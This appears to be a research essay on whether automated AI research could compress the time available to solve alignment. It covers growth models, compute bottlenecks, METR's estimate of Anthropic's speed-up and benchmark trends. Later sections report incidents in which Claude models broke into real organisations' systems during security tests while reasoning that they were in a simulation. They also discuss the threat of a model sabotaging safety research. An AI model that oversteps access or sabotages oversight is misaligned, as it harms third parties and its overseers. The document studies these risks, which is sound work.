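| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 3 months |

The gap assumed earlier between visible and dangerous systems is also a thousandfold, so the last column gives the alignment window if chips contribute nothing. Progress can be fast even as it slows down. At r = 0.7, for example, software becomes about 30 times as efficient in the first ten months, similar to the present yearly growth in effective compute from hardware and software combined.

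When r is above 1, the equations imply infinite efficiency within a finite time, which nobody expects to happen. Software must eventually approach physical limits, and r must then fall below 1. Ord adds that each round of improvement takes time. If that time stays fixed, growth can be very fast but can't become infinite by a particular date, however large each improvement is. For growth to become infinite in a finite time, training runs and tests would have to keep getting shorter.

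Ord also objects to the name. The standard model describes more copies of the same researcher, so he calls it an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. He treats this model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. But the distinction between more copies and more intelligent systems matters for alignment, because a million copies of a system don't necessarily have any dangerous ability that one copy lacks.

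### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. They usually measure effort by counting the people working or publishing in a field. Eth and Davidson collected the following estimates, most of them from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning games from less experience | 1.6 |
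| Solving logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They put the most weight on image recognition, where the 90% interval runs from 0.8 to 2.4. The last figure, four, is much cruder. It comes from dividing the typical algorithm's annual efficiency gain of 28% by the roughly 7% growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States.

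Post-training and improvements in ability would raise these figures, and Eth and Davidson's initial best guess is 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips for their experiments and automated researchers on fixed hardware would not.

Newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which Chan and colleagues cite, range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI. In two of those subfields, the 90% interval includes values below 1. Chan and colleagues calculate from the averages that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, if nothing else held it back.

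That calculation depends heavily on a second number, p. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of research by 2^p, and the exponent in the doubling formula becomes p(1−r)/r. The simple version above sets p at 1. The averages that Chan and colleagues use imply a p of 1.4, so twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. That is surprising, because people working in parallel usually duplicate some of each other's work. If p were 0.3, the median in a later Forethought model, the same r would give a tenfold acceleration only after about six years.

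The estimates of r are also based on the compute needed to train a system, whereas the model needs r for the compute needed to run each copy, which determines how many AI researchers a company can run. Nobody knows how similar the two values are.

### How many years of progress might fit into one

Davidson and Tom Houlden simulated the loop in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They assumed a company replaced each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, while its stock of chips stayed the same. They then simulated thousands of possible futures, drawing the uncertain quantities from a range of values each time.

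The median r was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Davidson and Houlden reached the median by starting with the 1.4 for image recognition and doubling it, because better training produces smarter AI as well as more of it. They raised it to 4 for post-training, then lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing. They lowered it again to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for ideas that work only at new scales, and finally to 1.2 because the easiest improvements would already be gone. Only the starting figure was an estimate of r from data, so the median depends heavily on judgement.

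They found a roughly 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent rate, from hardware and software together. They assume effective compute has been growing tenfold a year, so three years of progress equals a thousandfold gain. On these figures, a three-year alignment window is more likely than not to shrink to less than one year.

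The feedback loop has little effect on this result. Davidson and Houlden assume that automation immediately makes software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. They attribute half of recent progress to software, so a sixfold speed-up is enough to deliver three years of progress in one. Under these assumptions, the initial speed-up has about a 60% chance of exceeding six and about a 17% chance of exceeding 20, which would deliver ten years of progress in one. Feedback accelerates progress in some simulations and fails to prevent a slowdown in others, but the headline figures are almost the same as they would be if the initial speed-up stayed constant.

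The initial speed-up is therefore the crucial assumption, and the evidence for it is mostly opinion. Five AI researchers who answered a survey guessed that such a workforce would make overall progress between 2 and 20 times as fast. Other methods put the speed-up in software progress at 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median to be cautious, partly because weaker AI systems will probably have made many of the easy improvements before full automation. A version of the model that includes these earlier systems still gives about a 60% chance of three years of progress in one year. It raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year to 32%, probably because it uses more generous values for r and for the remaining room for improvement.

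How long rapid progress could last depends on how much room for improvement remains, which Davidson and Houlden put at 6 to 16 powers of ten. They reason that training an automated researcher might take 10,000 times as much computing as a human brain uses while it learns, and that the brain is far from the best possible learner. They call the amount of room left a massive remaining uncertainty. The largest historical gain they cite is a hundredfold improvement in three years.

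### Would a shortage of chips stop it?

AI researchers need to run experiments as well as think. If the number of chips stays fixed, a million additional researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. Researchers at Epoch AI made this objection with a formula that economists use for factories, which combines two inputs that can partly replace each other:

pace of progress = [½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

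K is compute for experiments, L is research labour, and today's level of each is 1. The number ρ (rho) measures how well one can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, a shortage of either one limits the pace of research. If L then grows without limit while K stays at 1, L^ρ approaches zero, so the pace cannot exceed (½)^(1/ρ). When ρ is −0.2, that limit is 2^5, or 32 times today's pace.

| Research labour, with compute fixed | Pace if ρ = 0 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = −0.4 |
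|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times today's | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1 million times | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 32 | 5.7 |

The value of −0.4 comes from a study of American manufacturing. With a limit of 5.7, progress could not keep accelerating for long and would slow down again as ideas became harder to find. Even so, if hardware and software each account for half of normal progress, and hardware keeps growing as usual, software progress at 5.7 times its normal pace would make overall progress more than three times as fast. If that pace lasted, a three-year alignment window would shrink to about 11 months.

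Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also by Davidson, argues that factories are a poor guide. Economists typically study cases where the ratio of labour to equipment changes by about a factor of two, and nobody has tested the formula for changes of a thousandfold or more. Estimates over longer periods also put ρ closer to zero, perhaps because companies eventually reorganise to make better use of whatever is plentiful. Reorganising might take a factory years but fast-thinking AI researchers only days or weeks.

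The economic studies also deal with more workers rather than better ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Better researchers can design more informative experiments, catch mistakes in them before they run, and stop hopeless ones early. They could also turn to work that needs few chips, such as prompting and scaffolding. A chip shortage would stop progress only if it blocked all these routes.

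Davidson also argues that research needs experiments rather than compute as such, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, and so grow with them. Davidson replies, much as he did to Josephson, that algorithms have kept improving even though experiments of that size have become rarer. This record is weaker evidence about a world with fixed hardware because, as Josephson noted, even small experiments have been growing.

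Davidson thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. The table shows why he expects chips to matter little at first and much more later, since the columns for those two values are fairly close at a hundred times today's labour but far apart at a million times. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year.

### What the laboratories' spending suggests

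Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace the factory figures with data from AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, compute and its price. They wanted to know how research compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

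The result is an elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1 ÷ (1−ρ). If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute fairly well, but if it is below 1, a shortage of either holds back research. In that case, Whitfill and Wu argue, software progress could explode only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. They consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

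Whitfill and Wu got an elasticity of 2.58 when they measured compute directly, which means that labour easily replaces compute. They got −0.10 when they instead counted how many near-frontier experiments a company could run. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

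The two results differ because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If researchers need calculations, companies appear to have been replacing people with compute as it got cheaper. But if researchers need near-frontier experiments, companies appear to have been paying more for something they couldn't do without.

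The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, as one news report suggested for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also doubtful because it depends heavily on what counts as training. Denain and Wu later estimated that the final training runs of released models took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

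### Progress that came from larger training runs

Anson Ho raises a different problem in his 2026 essay for Epoch AI. Models of the feedback loop treat software progress as the result of research effort, sometimes combined with compute for experiments. They leave out the growth of training runs, although some methods save far more compute in large runs than in small ones. If larger runs produced much of the measured gain, researchers contributed less to it, and the true r on fixed hardware is lower than estimated.

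Ho also sees a reason to raise r. Several estimates assumed that software becomes about three times as efficient each year, and he now thinks the figure is closer to ten. If research effort grew at the same rate as before, this alone would roughly double r. He can't tell exactly how the two corrections balance, but he thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before looking into the question. He puts the chance of 100,000-fold software progress in a year at about 15%, near the lower end of Davidson's range.

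Davidson and Houlden had already made a rough correction of this kind by lowering r from 3 to 1.7, a little over 40%. That is close to Forethought's later calculation, described above, that holding compute fixed would have roughly halved the pace of progress between 2017 and 2025. But almost all of the remaining progress in that calculation came from the transformer, so the right correction might be much larger for a period without such an invention. It might be smaller if most progress comes from better data. Ho thinks automated researchers could perhaps keep improving AI by building better training environments, though nobody knows how strongly those gains depend on scale.

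### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that sustained accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim and that its supporters haven't produced strong enough evidence for it. He points out that rapid growth often levels off. A well-known 1960 model projected that world population would become infinite by 2026, but population growth has since slowed.

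He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. The productivity of chip research fell 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies spent vastly more on research.

The standard model already allows for this, since each doubling takes more research than the last even when r is well above 1. Chips are a weak example for Thorstad's argument. Eth and Davidson report that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research has halved the cost of computing about seven times, which corresponds to an r of 7. Davidson thinks this may be an overestimate. The spending covers equipment as well as people, so r for labour alone would be lower. Even so, a steep fall in research productivity is clearly compatible with an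 r above 1.

Bottlenecks are a more serious objection. If nine-tenths of a process can become infinitely fast and the last tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. AI research might contain a part that can't speed up, such as judging which projects are worthwhile. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) offers a partial answer by separating two effects of better AI. Greater efficiency supplies more AI labour for tasks AI can already do, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If that share keeps shrinking, so does the bottleneck. But the paper's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which could be a bottleneck even after AI has taken over every human task.

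Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and the prediction of protein structures. The standard model avoids this problem by counting copies instead of measuring intelligence. Counting copies is enough to explain why research might speed up, but not how much more capable the resulting systems would be. Chan and colleagues also have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in direct proportion to gains in capability, which they admit is questionable.

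*Rebooting the singularity*, a post introducing a paper co-written by Davidson, answers critics such as Thorstad by distinguishing a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. The paper argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. The calculations above support the claim about worry, at least for the alignment window. A few years of fast progress could use up the window even if progress then slowed, so much of the danger would remain even if Thorstad is right to doubt sustained growth over many orders of magnitude.

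One reader of the post doubted that copies of an AI are worth as much as additional people, because the copies share blind spots. The poster replied that the copies could work on different problems and learn different things, while a company that keeps hiring has to accept weaker candidates. This disagreement concerns p as well as r, and measurements could help resolve it.

### An experiment that could decide between these views

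Some obvious experiments would reveal little about ρ. Suppose a laboratory cut a team's compute to a tenth. With equal weights, the formula predicts that research would fall to 32% of its former pace if ρ is 0, 28% if it is −0.2 and 24% if it is −0.4. These differences would be too small to distinguish from noise. *AI 2027* put this question to AI researchers, who guessed that progress would be 40% slower. Their answer suggests that compute has less weight than the formula gives it, but it tells us little about ρ.

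Adding labour would distinguish better between the views. A company could give the same research problem and chips to ten AI agents, then a hundred, then a thousand, and measure how much compute their best methods save. For a hundredfold increase in labour, the speed-ups predicted under the different views are 10, 6 and 3.9. The agents would have to be good enough to do the research unaided, and the company would have to check their methods in larger training runs, because small tests can mislead.

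The agents might also speed up research less than expected because they duplicate each other's work. The company could measure this effect by increasing agents and chips together, so that each agent has as much compute as before. If a hundred times as many agents and chips still bring less than a hundredfold speed-up, duplication is the likely cause.

A further comparison would test Whitfill and Wu's two versions by keeping the number of agents and chips fixed while requiring the methods to work in larger and larger models. If progress slowed sharply as the models grew, that would indicate that researchers need near-frontier experiments, and a fixed stock of chips would be a serious obstacle. If progress hardly slowed, researchers could learn enough from small experiments, and Davidson's view would look much stronger.

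Epoch AI's essay suggests related work, including larger versions of the experiments that remove one component at a time. Chan and colleagues want companies to disclose how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, which would improve the estimates of r without new experiments. Only the companies that are automating their research have much of this information.

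## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Anthropic let outsiders see some of this information in 2026, and METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Unlike the simulations and growth models, these results concern what has already happened at one company whose researchers use AI heavily.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

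Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that connection reviewed the work.

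METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that most but not all of the team held this view.

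If dangerous abilities grow at the same pace as these scores, a three-year window to solve alignment shrinks to about 28 months at 1.3 times the old pace, 18 months at twice the old pace, and 12 months at three times.

Readers can't check the central judgement. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would have helped to settle the dispute about whether a shortage of chips will hold back automated research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. Both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence, even with full access to it.

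Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it split its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion about this. The check would have shown whether alignment research was getting its share of the speedup.

### The benchmark trend

The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude Mythos Preview's score had appeared to jump. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By that estimate, the last year brought roughly two years of progress at the old rate.

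That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before October 2025 would also make its later acceleration look larger. If Anthropic was partly catching up, 1.4 is the better guide to how fast the frontier is moving. But that figure also includes companies that may have automated less of their research, so it could understate the effect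 of automation at a company that relies on it heavily.

Anthropic's estimates were slightly lower. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the report's private version was just below a twofold speedup. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speedup.

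In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it disagrees with Anthropic about what the same evidence shows, and thinks the models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

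METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR had no decisive evidence for this, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

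METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation for the acceleration that began in late 2025. But it thinks causes other than AI still played a considerable part at that time. New training methods can cause such an acceleration without automated research. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought both a one-off jump and a trend roughly two to three times as fast on three measures of capability, but no acceleration on a fourth.

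Together, METR's two central figures imply that AI raised the pace of progress about 1.7-fold. The effect on software must be larger, because hardware growth did not speed up. If hardware and software each contributed half of earlier progress, software would have to advance about 2.4 times as fast. METR's figures therefore suggest that partial automation has a substantial effect, but one well below the median eightfold speed-up in software that Davidson and Houlden assumed for full automation.

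### More code, faster tasks and faster progress

Some published figures are much larger than 1.9, mostly because they measure something else. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

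Even a genuine gain in coding speed raises a researcher's output by less, because coding is only part of the job. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week writing code and 20 hours on everything else. If AI doubles the speed of coding, the same work takes 10 + 20 = 30 hours, so the overall gain is 40 ÷ 30, or 1.33-fold. If coding took no time at all, the researcher would still be only twice as fast. In general,

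overall gain = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)

where f is the share of working time that AI speeds up and s is the factor by which it does so. With an eightfold gain in coding speed, coding would have to take up 57% of the original working time for total output to double.

Kwa (2026), who works at METR, applied several standard economic models to the eightfold figure. All of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher produces. This result depends on each line of code being as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

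People also use AI for tasks that aren't valuable enough to justify a person's time. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, a job the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened, so the fixes were useful but did not save the company four years of work.

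Progress speeds up less than researchers' output does, because experiments and training runs also need chips. Under the earlier formula for labour and compute, with equal weights and ρ at 0, a fourfold increase in research labour doubles the pace of software progress. If software accounts for half of all progress and hardware grows as before, overall progress becomes only 1.5 times as fast. METR's estimate is somewhat higher, so by October research labour may have increased more than fourfold, or chips may limit research less than the formula implies.

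### What staff believe about their own speed

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions what this answer means. It says that a gain equivalent to making every employee four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking, would have enormous consequences for AI progress and is very unlikely.

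By October, staff estimates in informal polls on the messaging service Slack had reached 12-fold. Brinsa gives this as the average and EconoTimes as the highest estimate. METR gave the polls little weight, partly because people had voted without much thought.

| Measure | Compared with | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer, second quarter of 2026 | 2024 | 8 |
| Staff estimates of their own output, March 2026 | Working without AI | 4 |
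| Staff estimates in Slack polls, October 2026 | Working without AI | up to 12 |
| Anthropic's benchmark progress since October 2025 | Its earlier pace | 1.9 |

A randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 gives good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed. It found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower, although the developers believed the tools had made them faster.

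That result is now old, and repeating the trial has proved difficult. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain that many developers refused to take part in the follow-up because they didn't want to work without AI. The follow-up therefore probably missed the people who benefit most and underestimated the gain. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, so nobody could reliably measure how long each task took.

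Surveys can mislead in the other direction too. In February 2026, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that its models carried very little risk from automated research. METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. It also noted that AI could speed up research substantially long before it automated the whole process.

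### What models do well and badly in research

Models are strongest where someone else has set the goal and a computer can check the result. Anthropic tests each new Claude model on making the code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

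Anthropic also had a group of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

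How well AI chooses the next step in research is harder to measure. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unproductive detour, and asked models to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the suggestions. Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%. This shows improvement between models, but not that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic picked only moments when the researchers had chosen badly.

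Anthropic acknowledges that large gaps remain in AI's ability to decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. METR likewise found that AI could not yet by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that this might change. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an automated research intern, but that label does not imply any particular speed-up.

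Anthropic says the missing judgement may matter less than it seems, because most progress comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could speed up the steady improvements behind most past progress, but the argument gives less reason to expect automated researchers to find another breakthrough like the transformer. Some observers expect the gaps to close soon anyway. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027.

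### Time horizons

METR's time horizons provide a longer record. According to Anthropic, the time they take to double fell from about seven months to about four. A constant doubling time means steady exponential growth. If AI were accelerating its own development, the doubling time should keep falling.

A single fall isn't enough to show this, because a one-time change such as the arrival of reasoning models could also have caused it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic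 error in the human times could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check could not rule out that METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would bias the trend.

Doublings may not be equally difficult either. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

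This can reverse the apparent direction of a trend. The task horizon of Anthropic's models rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to about 90 minutes a year later and 12 hours a year after that. Growth looks like it slowed over the full range, from about 22-fold in the first year to eightfold in the second. But much of the first year's growth fell within the easy range, below 30 minutes. Counting only the growth beyond that point, the horizon rose threefold in the first year and eightfold in the second, so progress seems to have sped up. Three models are too few to establish which is right, but they show how much the answer depends on the scale.

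### A steady speed-up or a loop

People who agree that AI is speeding up research disagree about where this leads. Toner, Beers and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers see the beginning of a rapid acceleration, while others see an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

At least three patterns could produce faster average progress over the past year. Mythos Preview might have been a single step up, after which progress returned to its old pace. The pace might have risen once and then stayed constant. Or it might still be rising, as it would if each model sped up the development of the next.

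Mowshowitz notes that scores from public models alone are compatible with a one-time jump. METR also had scores from unreleased models, which make a lasting acceleration more likely but don't rule out a mixture of the two. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before matches METR's graph quite well. In that case, part of the 1.9-fold acceleration was a one-time gain, possibly from a larger model.

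The data therefore support a real speed-up, probably due in large part to AI, but they neither show that the speed-up is strengthening itself nor count much against a feedback loop. In the feedback model, r determines whether each doubling takes less time than the one before, and a single year with one bend in the curve is too little data to estimate r. The speed-up was larger than some forecasters expected. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

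Another year of scores would help to distinguish the three patterns. Anthropic's models gained about 16 points a year before the acceleration and have gained about 29 a year since. If Mythos was only a one-time jump, the next year should bring about 16 points. A constant faster pace would bring about 29, spread evenly over the year. If the pace doubled smoothly over the year, the total would be about 42, with roughly 17 in the first half and 25 in the second. These differences are large enough to notice if the benchmarks can still measure progress, but scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are getting close to the maximum, which could hide an acceleration.

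A gain of 42 points would still not prove that AI was the cause, since Anthropic might have hired more people or found a better training method. METR's records include when most employees first got access to each model, sometimes long before the public did. If progress repeatedly sped up a few months after those dates, while hiring and compute grew at their usual rates, that would be much stronger evidence of a loop.

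## The time between visible and consequential alignment problems

Faster AI research takes away less of the time available to solve alignment if problems first appear in systems far weaker than the dangerous ones. Under Premise 6, however, a system in which a problem is visible is only slightly weaker than one in which it is dangerous. Testing this premise requires defining when a problem becomes visible and when it becomes dangerous.

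### What makes a problem visible

An alignment problem is visible once researchers can reproduce it, recognise it as an alignment problem and study it. Even a plausible prediction that future AI will deceive its makers doesn't meet this standard, because nobody can test a remedy on a system that doesn't exist yet. A strange event that nobody can reproduce doesn't meet it either. If a company keeps a problem secret, the problem is visible only to its own staff.

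Developers can have evidence of an alignment problem long before they recognise it. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a faulty setup had connected them. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. In September it revised this view, and it now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that they were in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against it. The transcripts had shown this alignment problem from the start. A fourth incident took place in January, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed the relevant transcripts.

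### What makes a problem consequential

A problem is consequential once it can cause severe harm that people can't undo. A company can often restore deleted records from a backup, but nobody can reverse a deadly attack or easily regain control from an AI system that resists correction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

Whether an alignment problem is consequential depends on the system's access as well as its ability. A model that is harmless in a sealed test might be dangerous when it runs a power grid. Publishing a model's weights can also make a flaw impossible to fully correct, since the developer can no longer withdraw every copy.

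Sabotage of safety research is harder to classify. If a company uses a subtly misaligned model to help train the next one, and the flaw passes to a successor too capable to correct, the company might lose its last chance to fix the problem years before anyone gets hurt.

### A simple model of the window

The earlier formula for the window is easier to use with powers of ten:

window in years = d ÷ r

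Here d is the distance between the visible and consequential points, in powers of ten of effective compute, and r is the yearly growth of effective compute in the same unit. Suppose hardware contributes 0.6 to r, a fourfold yearly increase, and software contributes 0.5, roughly a threefold one. The table shows the resulting window in years for three values of d.

| Case | r | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 |
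|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware alone | 0.6 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Hardware and software | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Software progress twice as fast | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.9 |
| An early jump of 1.5 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.45 | 1.4 |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured d for any serious problem. The jump of 1.5 is a 32-fold gain, which falls between the estimated gains from early reasoning models and from the transformer.

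The last row applies if the jump comes soon after the problem becomes visible. A later jump shortens the window less. If the jump is equally likely at any moment during the 1.8 years, the average window for a distance of 2 is about one year.

The model treats both points as sharp, although a problem may become visible gradually and be dangerous in some uses long before others. It assumes that researchers notice a problem as soon as the system is capable enough to show it, which the January incident contradicts. It also leaves out safeguards, which can keep a capable system from doing harm, and how much research people do in the time available.

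Different problems have different distances, so an average can be misleading. If half of all serious problems had a distance of 4 and the other half had a distance of 0, the average window would still be 1.8 years, but half the problems would arrive without warning. The distance can be negative if the first visible sign of a problem is a catastrophe.

### How researchers use the time

Alignment researchers use this time partly for trial and error. By the earlier estimates, developers need between 5 and 15 months to take a new method from its first small test to a released model. A window of 1.8 years allows about four fast attempts or one slow one, while a window of 0.45 years allows one fast attempt at most. Researchers can test some remedies more quickly because they need only a small model or a little extra training.

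Failures also reveal gaps in the tests. Before the 2026 incidents, Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. It has since added one to its pre-release tests. Within about two months of the first disclosure, it had a detailed account of what the models did wrong but still couldn't identify a single root cause. A five-month window would have left little time to develop and check a remedy.

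Institutions usually need much longer. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak uses aviation as a comparison. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident per 16 million flights, but airlines and regulators took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled by a factor of roughly 100. Barak also mentions MD5, a method for checking that files are genuine. Experts knew of its weaknesses in 1996, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems still used it in 2020.

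AI safety doesn't yet have the basis for such standards. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes its pilot assessment of misalignment risk inside four AI companies, which took place only in early 2026. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. She thinks researchers first need much more public evidence about the risk and what companies are doing to manage it.

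Companies can react faster than that when a failure is public. Cotra notes that after the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety.

### Shlegeris and Wentworth on whether more time helps

In 2022 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, argued that the speed of the transition to advanced AI greatly affects which alignment work is useful. If the transition is gradual, powerful AI will be important to the economy before it can take over. Many more people will then work on alignment, and they will be able to study systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones. In that case, he argued, researchers today should prepare for those later efforts, for example by developing methods that companies could afford to adopt. If the transition is abrupt, the world will still look much like today's during the year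 before it, and a small group of people who are already worried will have to prepare a solution without such systems to study.

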